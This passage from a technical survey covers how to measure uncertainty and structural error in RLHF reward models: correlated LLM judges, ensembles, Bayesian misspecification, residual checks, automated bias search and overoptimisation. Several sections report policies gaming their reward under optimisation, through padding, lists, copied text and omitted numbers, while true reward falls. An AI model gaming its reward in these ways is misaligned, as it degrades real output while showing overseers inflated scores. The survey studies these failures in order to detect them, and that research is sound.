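These figures match a real panel of nine language models, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested as judges. The models came from seven families and were all released in 2024 or 2025. Kohli prompted them to assess texts and did not train them as reward models. On 1,000 items from MNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, they judged which of two responses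 is better.

| Test | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote correct | Best single judge correct | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but a developer would need the correct answers to identify that judge. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

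Item difficulty, as measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of annotator disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the original correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

The effective number of independent judges can be higher than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In comparisons of systems using 100 pairs at a time, treating every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation.

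### What searching does to the remaining error

Averaging leaves some error in the score, and optimisation then selects for it. The simplest case is best-of-K sampling, in which the policy writes K responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the ensemble overrates that response. If v is the variance of the average score's error, and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, then

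expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K).

To prove this, let z_k be the error on response k. For any positive λ, exp(λ · max z_k) is at most the sum of exp(λ · z_k) over all K responses. Taking averages and then logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most log K/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 log K/v) minimizes this bound and gives the formula. On average, the chosen response is worse than the best of the K by at most twice the minimized bound.

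With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for 10 responses and 3.7 for 1,000. These are fairly close to the exact values given earlier for independent normal errors, 1.5 and 3.2. The next table shows how much an ensemble helps when K is 1,000 and each member's error has a variance of 1.

| Ensemble | Variance of the mean's error | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.7 |
| Nine models, ρ = 0.44 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
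| Unlimited models, ρ = 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| Nine independent models | 0.11 | 1.2 |

Nine correlated models choosing among 1,000 responses have the same bound as one model choosing among 32. The ensemble helps, but a developer can cancel the benefit by having it choose among more responses.

The formula assumes that the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may start to produce responses with much larger shared errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but the extended bound holds only if the errors stay as small on average, given everything the search has already found. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble.

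They also ran a small test on real reward models. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and five reward models scored them. They tried all 31 ensembles, from single models to the full set of five, and used 120 of the problems for the final comparison. Going from one model to five reduced the overstatement by 0.11 on the models' score scale. The share of problems for which the ensemble chose a correct answer rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average of all five chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

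The test covered one task and one weak answer-writing model, which got only 3% of its answers right. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error from 80 pairs of answers, but it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Different fine-tuning and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues had already tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

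All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when choosing the best of many responses. Pairs of the largest models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases when they shared pretraining, and in 40% when their pretraining differed.

When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. An ensemble with shared pretraining would therefore have revealed only 0.25 of the 0.53 points of overstatement that different pretraining revealed. The other 0.28 points were error shared by the models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Neither comparison can detect error shared by all five pretrained models.

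Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also chose better responses. The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the original policy.

| Reward used for the choice | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

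These figures use the plain average of the members' scores. More cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score, generally made little difference. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed errors that came from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on that data, to compare the responses. Its comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation in policies trained by reinforcement learning.

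Some failures occurred with every ensemble member. About 8% of the helpful answers in the preference data contained lists, and raters preferred answers with lists no more often than they rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is a simple way to avoid numerical errors.

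Eisenstein and colleagues think ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The ensemble's preference for lists fits this explanation. Raters' choices in the data had no visible link to lists, so the preference seems to have come from something the five pretrained models had in common.

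The reward models disagreed more about how to rank a policy's responses as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. A developer tracking this disagreement would have had some warning that the policy's responses were becoming unlike the reward models' training data, but no warning about the lists.

### Making structural error visible

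The case for ensembles is stronger when the members differ in more than their random seeds. If they have different hypothesis classes, their structural errors can also differ, and those differences contribute to disagreement. In the answer-length example, a line and a curve fitted to the same unlimited ratings would differ by 3.25 at 400 words, which is the line's entire structural error there.

Training models on different kinds of feedback can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a majority that slightly prefers option A and a minority that strongly prefers option B, models fitted to choices all rank A first, while a model fitted to numerical ratings ranks B first. This disagreement persists however much data the developer collects, and it would alert them that the choices don't record how strongly people hold their preferences.

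Members can also differ in their link function, the formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater chooses one response over another. When raters pick at random one time in ten, as in the earlier example, a Bradley–Terry model estimates a true difference of 5 as 2.8, but a model whose link function allows for random choices recovers 5. Both models score the same response higher, but with a KL penalty of β = 1, the gap of 2.2 between their estimates changes the trained policy's odds of producing that response rather than the other by a factor of about 9.

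These are constructed cases, and the evidence from real models is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differ only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. By Kish's formula, ten judges that differ only in seed would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, and ten different models to about 3.2.

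Kohli found that using models from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective size to 1.9. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators had an effective size of between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three language tests of this kind. A developer who wants a diverse ensemble therefore has to measure error correlation against known answers, because which company made each model is a poor guide to it.

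Some developers build the diversity into one network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied parts of a network into eight "experts", trained them to specialise in different inputs, and merged them back into a single reward model. Policies trained against the merged model generally scored higher on a larger reference model than policies trained against ensembles of four seeds. This is weak evidence about structural error, because the reference model had trained on the same preference data and would share any mistakes that came from that data. The reference score still fell after peaking.

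Even when different members reveal a structural error, averaging their scores may be a poor way to use the information. The average of the line and the curve at 400 words is about 1.6, while the true reward is 0. Disagreement also doesn't show which member is wrong, and with few ratings the curve might have been further off than the line. A developer could find out which is wrong by asking people to rate the disputed answers. Gleave and Irving's negative result doesn't rule out this kind of active learning, because their ensemble members all shared one architecture and one pretrained model.

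## Can a Bayesian reward model represent its own misspecification?

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by comparing several fitted models. A Bayesian reward model instead keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of one model. The developer chooses a prior p(θ), the plausibility of each parameter value before any ratings arrive, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | ratings) ∝ p(ratings | θ) · p(θ).

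The updated distribution is called the posterior. Each θ assigns a score to every response, so the posterior gives a range of scores for each response, and the width of that range can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

For the line θL fitted to ratings of short answers, a flat prior gives a normal posterior centred on the least-squares slope. The posterior's standard deviation equals the spread between refits on fresh ratings, so it includes the sampling noise that an ordinary ensemble leaves out, and the developer can compute it from a single dataset. But after 10,000 ratings, the posterior prediction at L = 4 is 3.25 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the true reward of 0 is 94 standard deviations away.

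### Approximating the posterior of a large network

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over billions of parameters, so developers approximate one for a small part of the network and treat the rest as known. The simplest version is a Bayesian last layer, which *RewardUQ* (2026) compares with other methods. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding z (a list of numbers), and the reward is a weighted sum θ · z in which only the weights θ are uncertain.

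Under the Bradley–Terry model the posterior for θ has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable θ, with a covariance H⁻¹ that matches the posterior's curvature at that point. If the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, then

H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The factor w is 0.25 when the model scores the two equally and shrinks as the scores move apart. The standard deviation of a response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

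Suppose z holds only two numbers, one for politeness and one for accuracy. In 10,000 training pairs with nearly tied scores, the two responses differ by 1 in politeness and have the same accuracy. With λ = 1, the weight on politeness has a posterior standard deviation of 0.02, while the weight on accuracy keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. The posterior correctly shows that the comparisons contained no information about accuracy. If the embedding had no number for accuracy, however, the posterior would not include a weight for it and could not show this uncertainty.

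Developers can extend the posterior deeper into the network with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which fine-tune each large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 17 million. A Laplace approximation over the adapters covers some uncertainty about the embedding, but it still assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct.

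### Where the posterior settles when every candidate is wrong

Let θ* be the pseudo-true parameter, the member of the class closest to the truth in KL divergence. Apart from the prior and sampling noise, the posterior odds of any other θ against θ* after n ratings follow

log odds ≈ −n · [KL(truth ‖ θ) − KL(truth ‖ θ*)].

The posterior depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so it would not change if every member of the class were further from the truth by the same amount. It measures how well the candidates fit relative to each other, and its probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them fit badly.

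In the length example, a slope of 0.25 would fit best if the ratings covered answers up to 400 words. But after only 100 ratings of short answers, the posterior odds against that slope are typically about a billion to one.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model becomes confined to a set of parameter values as data accumulate, and that this set may contain more than one value. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and proved that, under further conditions, the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

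When a learner chooses its own data, there may be no single parameter value for its posterior to settle on. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated a decision maker who assumed that reward was a quadratic function of the action. The true function was either two straight lines meeting at a corner or a quadratic with a dip around its peak. At each step, the decision maker drew a parameter value from the posterior, took the best action under that value, observed the reward and updated the posterior.

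In these simulations the most probable parameter value didn't converge to one point, and several limits could coexist. The average loss per step levelled off instead of shrinking towards zero, although Dai considers it fairly robust compared with the loss under a correct model. This resembles RLHF in which developers keep collecting ratings of the policy's latest responses, because the pseudo-true parameter depends on which responses people rate.

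### The width of the posterior

A wrong model can also give the posterior the wrong width, even as a measure of sampling error alone. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that with enough data the posterior is approximately normal, with covariance V⁻¹/n. Here V is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*. If one collected many fresh datasets and refitted the model to each, however, the estimates would scatter with covariance

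V⁻¹ Λ V⁻¹ / n,

where Λ is the covariance of the gradient of the log-likelihood for a single observation. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula because Λ sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, Λ equals V and the two covariances agree.

Their example is a model that assumes normal data with variance 1 when the real variance is σ², so V is 1 and Λ is σ². With σ = 2, a 95% posterior interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and with σ = 3, 49% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be.

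The theorem needs certain smoothness conditions, but *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) replaces them with concavity of the log-likelihood and log-prior. A Bayesian last layer with a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a normal prior has both properties.

Comparison data can produce the same mismatch. Suppose responses differ by 1 in some feature in half the pairs and by 3 in the other half, and raters choose the response with more of that feature 90% of the time in both halves. A Bradley–Terry model with one weight predicts 73% for the small difference and 96% for the large one. The sandwich standard deviation for that weight is 28% larger than the posterior standard deviation, so a 95% posterior interval would contain the pseudo-true weight about 87% of the time.

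The repair keeps the posterior's centre but replaces its covariance with the sandwich covariance matrix. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* shows that this generally lowers the long-run risk of decisions about the pseudo-true parameter.

But *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) objects that the sandwich correction ignores bias, the gap between what the model estimates and the truth. If the model is nearly right, the ordinary standard errors are nearly right too. If it is badly wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance of parameters that are "likely to be meaningless". The length example supports this objection. The line fits short answers well, so the sandwich widens its posterior by only 0.2%, and the prediction at L = 4 is still about 94 standard deviations too high.

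### When standard Bayes doesn't settle

Even convergence to the best available parameter isn't guaranteed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple problem in which it fails. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew X uniformly from −1 to 1 and set Y to pure noise. On tails, they set both X and Y to zero. The best prediction of Y is therefore zero everywhere.

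Grünwald and van Ommen fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and gave the simplest ones substantial prior probability. The class contained the right curve, a flat line at zero. Only the noise was misspecified, because it was modelled as equally large everywhere when half the points had none. With 100 points, standard Bayes produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly, though not as badly as unpenalised least squares. As more data arrived, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. When they removed the noiseless points, standard Bayes did very well.

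The exact points can cause harm even though they lie on the correct curve. Many wiggly curves also pass close to zero at X = 0 and then spread apart. Averaging their predictions gives a distribution that is narrow at X = 0 and wide elsewhere, which describes the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise could. Bayes' rule favours parameter values that together assign high probability to the data, so it can favour this mixture even though each curve in it predicts Y poorly.

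Their remedy is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η:

p_η(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^η · p(θ).

Setting η to 1 gives standard Bayes, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At η = 0.4, 100 observations count roughly as much as 40 would in standard Bayes. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by testing how well each observation is predicted from the earlier ones. It measures the average loss of individual parameter values drawn from the posterior, not the loss of their averaged prediction, so a mixture of bad curves doesn't score well just because their average fits. In this experiment, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well.

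When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single large model instead of choosing between degrees, standard Bayes eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. They say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause such failures. Their result shows that such failures can occur, which is useful for reward modelling, where some comparisons are obvious to every rater and others are decided almost at random.

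*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested four ways of choosing η. The method that generally came closest to the nominal coverage resamples the data many times and adjusts η until the posterior regions are wide enough. In some examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods.

Tempering wouldn't fix the line in the length example either. With a flat prior, changing η changes the width of the posterior but leaves the slope at 0.8125. To bring the true reward at L = 4 within two standard deviations after 10,000 ratings, the developer would need an η of about 1/2,200, which is like keeping only five of the ratings. Ratings of short answers would give the developer no reason to choose such a small η, because the line fits them well.

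### Enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that all these failures come from a class that is too small. If the developer suspects that reward isn't a straight line in length, the prior should allow for curves. With the class aL + bL² and a flat prior on a and b, the structural error becomes parameter error, and the posterior represents it properly. The posterior variance of the prediction at L = 4 is

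(0.25/n) · (4, 16) M⁻¹ (4, 16)ᵀ, with M = [[1/3, 1/4], [1/4, 1/5]],

where M contains the averages of L², L³ and L⁴ over the training range. This comes to 3,392/n, so the posterior is as wide as the spread between refits of the curve, and on average it is centred on the true value of 0.

The answer depends heavily on the prior for the curvature b, whose true value is −0.25. The next table shows the average posterior prediction at L = 4 and its standard deviation.

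| Prior for b | 100 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 (the line) | 3.25 ± 0.35 | 3.25 ± 0.035 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.01 | 3.25 ± 0.37 | 3.10 ± 0.13 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.45 | 1.6 ± 4.1 | 0.03 ± 0.58 |
| Flat | 0 ± 5.8 | 0 ± 0.58 |

A developer who is nearly certain that the reward is linear does almost as badly as one who rules out curves entirely. The model class contains the true reward in both middle rows, but with the narrow prior it would take millions of ratings of short answers to bring the prediction close to zero.

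A vaguer prior and a larger class also require more data. If the developer adds a cubic term with a flat prior, the standard deviation at L = 4 rises to about 88 with 100 ratings and 8.8 with 10,000. Getting it back down to 0.58 would take about 2.3 million ratings. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a larger class is more likely to contain the truth but makes the best model harder to find. They also note that many papers on Bayesian neural networks define model uncertainty as uncertainty about the parameters, which leaves out misspecification.

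### A term for the model's own error

The developer may not know which terms to add. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a general method for computer models of physical systems, whose equations are always somewhat wrong. Applied to a reward model, it gives

rating = r_θ(x) + δ(x) + noise,

where the discrepancy δ is an unknown function that stands for whatever r_θ cannot represent. Its prior is usually a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions. The developer specifies how large δ typically is and how quickly it may change between one input and another, and the data then update δ together with θ.

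The data determine only the sum r_θ + δ. In the length example, a slope of 1 with δ = −L²/4 fits exactly as well as a slope of 0.8125 with δ = 0.1875L − L²/4. Only the prior on δ can favour one over the other. Using a simulated machine, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 that adding a discrepancy term recovers the physical parameters reliably only if the modeller has realistic prior information about the discrepancy. An ensemble's shared error is unidentifiable for the same reason.

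The confounding does not harm predicted ratings of short answers, because the data determine the sum well there. It matters a great deal for longer answers, which the data do not cover. Suppose the developer sees that the line fits the short ratings closely and so gives δ a typical size of 0.1, with a correlation that falls by a factor of e for every 100 words. With unlimited ratings of short answers, the model predicts a reward of about 3.0 at L = 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The true value is eight standard deviations away. A typical size of 2 would widen the standard deviation to 7.6, easily enough to cover the true value, but the short ratings would, if anything, favour the smaller size.

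A discrepancy term also covers only the kinds of error that its prior includes. Here δ depends only on length, so it can't represent the effect of a factual mistake or of who is asking. Because δ is part of the reward, it can't correct a wrong assumption about how raters turn rewards into choices either. The theorem from 2006 still applies to the enlarged model, so the posterior concentrates on the closest points in the support of the prior, however far those are from the truth. To find out whether even those points fit badly, the developer has to compare the model's predictions with data, for example through a posterior predictive check.

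### Comparisons of reward models that estimate their uncertainty

*RewardUQ* tested four methods on the same data: a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and a method that switches off random parts of the embedding and measures how much the score changes. The base models were Qwen 3 models, either general-purpose or already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The main metric rewarded confident correct rankings on RewardBench and penalised confident wrong ones. A ranking counted as confident if the two responses' uncertainty intervals didn't overlap.

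The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen gained the most from starting with a fine-tuned reward model. With a general base model, they did worse than methods that trained the whole network. One would expect this if much of the error is in the embedding, which a posterior over the last layer treats as fixed.

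The reported calibration was good, but it's a weak test of the posterior's width. The measure for the bounds penalises an interval only when it fails to contain the observed frequency, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The width of the intervals was also partly chosen, since they extended two standard deviations either way for the ensemble of small networks but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer. *RewardUQ* also drops the factor w from H to save computation. Since w is never more than 0.25, this at least halves the posterior's standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior.

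*RewardUQ* assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that every response has one fixed true reward. Under these assumptions, all uncertainty about the reward comes from limited data. *RewardUQ* also didn't train any policies against the reward models it compared, so its results can't show how the uncertainty estimates behave under optimisation.

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced PURM, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward and measures uncertainty by how much that distribution overlaps with those of other responses. They compared it with an ensemble of five reward models and a Bayesian model with several output heads, using ordinary chat data and five unfamiliar datasets covering mathematics, law, and Chinese and Japanese text. The ensemble and the Bayesian model each gave about the same uncertainty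 on every dataset, while PURM gave clearly higher uncertainty on the unfamiliar ones. They also trained policies on the rewards. The win rate of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked after about 600 steps, while a policy trained on PURM with a penalty for uncertainty kept improving for longer.

PURM's uncertainty can therefore help identify some unfamiliar inputs, where errors are often larger. In another test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, so that the worse response counted as the chosen one. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. They present this as correct behaviour, which it is for a measure of noise. But it also means that PURM's uncertainty can miss a mistake that most raters share, because the model becomes more certain as the mistake becomes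 more consistent.

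## How can structural error be detected?

An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share, and a posterior only compares candidates within its own class. A developer who suspects structural error therefore has to compare the model with something outside it, such as repeated labels, edited responses or people's ratings of what the trained policy writes. Each comparison can reveal a different symptom, but most of these symptoms can also have other causes.

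### Held-out error that stops falling

Developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the model's error on them. More training data shrinks only the parameter error, so the squared error on these examples should level off at the noise plus any structural error. The developer needs a separate estimate of the noise to tell whether any of the remaining error is structural.

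Repeated labels can provide an estimate of the label noise. If K people independently rate the same response, the developer takes the average squared distance of their ratings from the mean and multiplies it by K/(K − 1). Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *DEUP* that this gives the right noise variance on average, and it requires no model of the true rating. Comparisons allow a similar calculation. If two raters label every pair and disagree on 30% of the pairs, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities can't fall below half of that, 0.15.

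The estimated noise floor depends on whether the repeated labels come from different raters or the same one. Suppose 60% of raters firmly want one answer and 40% firmly want the other. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time, which puts the floor at 0.24, but one rater asked twice always gives the same answer, which puts it at zero. A reward model whose error levels off at 0.24 has reached the different-rater floor, but comparison with the same-rater floor shows that the model lacks information about who is asking.

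A plateau can also be too close to the noise level to detect. In the earlier example of a line fitted to ratings of short answers, the held-out error would level off at 0.2508, and the noise alone is 0.25. Even if the developer knew the noise exactly, they would need about 800,000 held-out ratings for that difference to reach two standard errors. They also couldn't tell from ratings of short answers how large the error is for long ones.

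Structural error is only one explanation for a clear plateau. A regularisation penalty that keeps its full weight as the data grow also produces one. The curve may also be flat because the model doesn't yet have enough data to learn anything. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size they tried barely beat chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons, and then improved steadily. A developer who had stopped at 1,500 might have mistaken the lack of data for a limit of the hypothesis class.

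### Patterns in the residuals

A residual is an observation minus the model's prediction. If the model has the right form, the residuals should look like noise. Among short answers, the line's residuals are positive on average below 75 words and negative above, because a straight line can't match the curve of the true reward. A developer could test for this curvature by adding a squared term to the fit, and would need about 1,300 ratings for the term to reach two standard errors. This is several hundred times fewer than the plateau requires, but the developer has to think of the right pattern to test.

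Control engineers routinely test a model's residuals for structural error in two ways. They check whether the residuals correlate with the system's past inputs, which would mean the model has missed part of the system's response. They also check whether successive residuals correlate with each other, which may only mean the disturbances change slowly. With N measurements, chance correlations rarely exceed 2/√N.

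In 1992 Roy Smith and John Doyle published a way to test the uncertainty bound as well as the nominal model. The test checks whether some perturbation Δ and some noise, each within its bound, could together have produced the recorded data. If no such combination exists, the engineer must reject the model or loosen a bound. Engineers call the method model invalidation because a model that passes may still be contradicted by the next experiment.

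Ratings of answers up to 100 words would not contradict the earlier bound on the line's error, 0.1875L, no matter how many there were. But at 400 words the bound implies that the true reward is at least 2.5, when it is actually 0, so a single rating there would probably show that the bound is wrong.

In 1999, Lennart Ljung proposed a method he called model error modelling, in which engineers fit a second model that predicts the first model's residuals from the plant's inputs. If the second model is indistinguishable from zero, the data don't contradict the first. Otherwise, it estimates how large the error is at each frequency, which the engineer can use to set the weight W in a robust design. In the length example, the method works because the line's error really is quadratic. A quadratic fitted to the residuals of 10,000 short answers would put that error at about −3.25 at 400 words, with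 a standard deviation of 0.58.

A developer can apply the same idea to comparisons by subtracting the predicted probability from each actual choice and checking whether these residuals correlate with response length, presentation order or the rater's identity. Residual tests compare a model with its labels, so they can't find mistakes in the labels. For example, if raters like padding and the network has learned to reward it, the residuals won't correlate with length.

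Bayesian statisticians use a related method, the posterior predictive check, which Zafar and Nicholls (2024) describe in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*. The modeller draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the original size from each draw, and computes a diagnostic on each simulated dataset. If the diagnostic on the real data is an outlier among the simulated values, the model probably has the wrong form. The diagnostic has to suit the error. In the length example, the total squared residual would look typical, but with enough ratings the correlation between the residuals and L² would be an outlier.

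Unlike a standard p-value, the proportion of simulated values below the real one isn't uniformly distributed when the model is correct, because the same data are used to fit and test the model. Zafar and Nicholls note that the test's false alarm rate is usually below the nominal rate. The test is also likely to miss some real misfits. One remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on another.

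Comparisons can also be used to test whether a single score can explain people's choices. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a general test of whether a set of comparisons fits the Bradley–Terry model. With three options, it is enough to add the log odds around the loop, which sum to zero if the model fits. In the earlier example of uneven attention, the sum is 0.85, and about 70 comparisons of each pair would put it two standard errors from zero. However, if each response appears in only one comparison, as in many preference datasets, there are no loops to test. A failed test also doesn't show why a single score fails.

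### Edits that change one feature

When good answers tend to be longer, ordinary accuracy can't show whether a reward model's scores depend on quality or length. The maths test by Fein and colleagues can separate the two because it includes both concise and padded correct answers. The older reward model that favoured padding scored padded correct answers above wrong ones at a high rate, but did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths. Its accuracy would have been high on a test set of long correct answers.

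For expressions of doubt, they specified in advance how a good reward model should rank answers. A plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hesitant correct answer, a hesitant wrong one, and a confident wrong one. A developer can then count violations of this order without collecting new preferences. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies the same principle to reward models that score each step of a solution, varying the structure of the reasoning while keeping the final answer equally correct.

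Such tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. One language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Another rewrites responses with and without each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response without it. The program keeps the most promising features, proposes variations on them and repeats the test.

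They ran it on a Skywork reward model that then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The search arrived at it through misspellings and repeated words, both of which had lowered the reward. In a follow-up test, adding invented details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would be expected to choose an answer with a 2.5-point advantage 92% of the time.

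These results depend on the prompts. The Skywork model favoured lists when users asked how to do everyday tasks, but not on a broad mixture of prompts. The results also depend on the judge, because the search can't find a bias that the judge shares.

Edits may also change more than the intended feature. Suppose a rewriting model is asked to lengthen a response and also corrects its grammar. If the extra length adds 0.2 to the score and the grammar adds 0.3, comparing the rewrite with the original gives length an apparent effect of 0.5. *RATE* (2024) rewrites the longer version back to the original length and compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected grammar, so the difference is 0.2. Wang and colleagues similarly rewrote both sides of each pair, and used rewriting models from three companies so that the side effects would vary.

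Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to guide a search for its failures, without a hand-prepared list of features. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe another source of hypotheses. Working at OpenAI, they trained a language model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a judge following the rubric made the same choices as a reward model. One reward model had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and its rubric favoured accepting the user's premise and a confident tone, and valued concrete output highly even if it had "minor inaccuracies". Rubrics for this reward model reached about 76% agreement with it, so they left much of its behaviour unexplained.

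An edit test shows that a feature raises the score, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the data or the hypothesis class. Retraining on different data can help distinguish these causes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six biases in a reward model, then rewrote rejected responses to contain such biases and fine-tuned on the new pairs. This made three reward models more robust to the biases, which suggests the networks could represent a better reward but had lacked the data to learn it.

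### Proxy and true reward under optimisation

The most direct symptom is that a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Measuring true reward with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored those policies with the gold model.

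If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β the later losses. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which requires choosing among about 1,400 responses, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

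Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, only β needed to vary with size. More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less regularly. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

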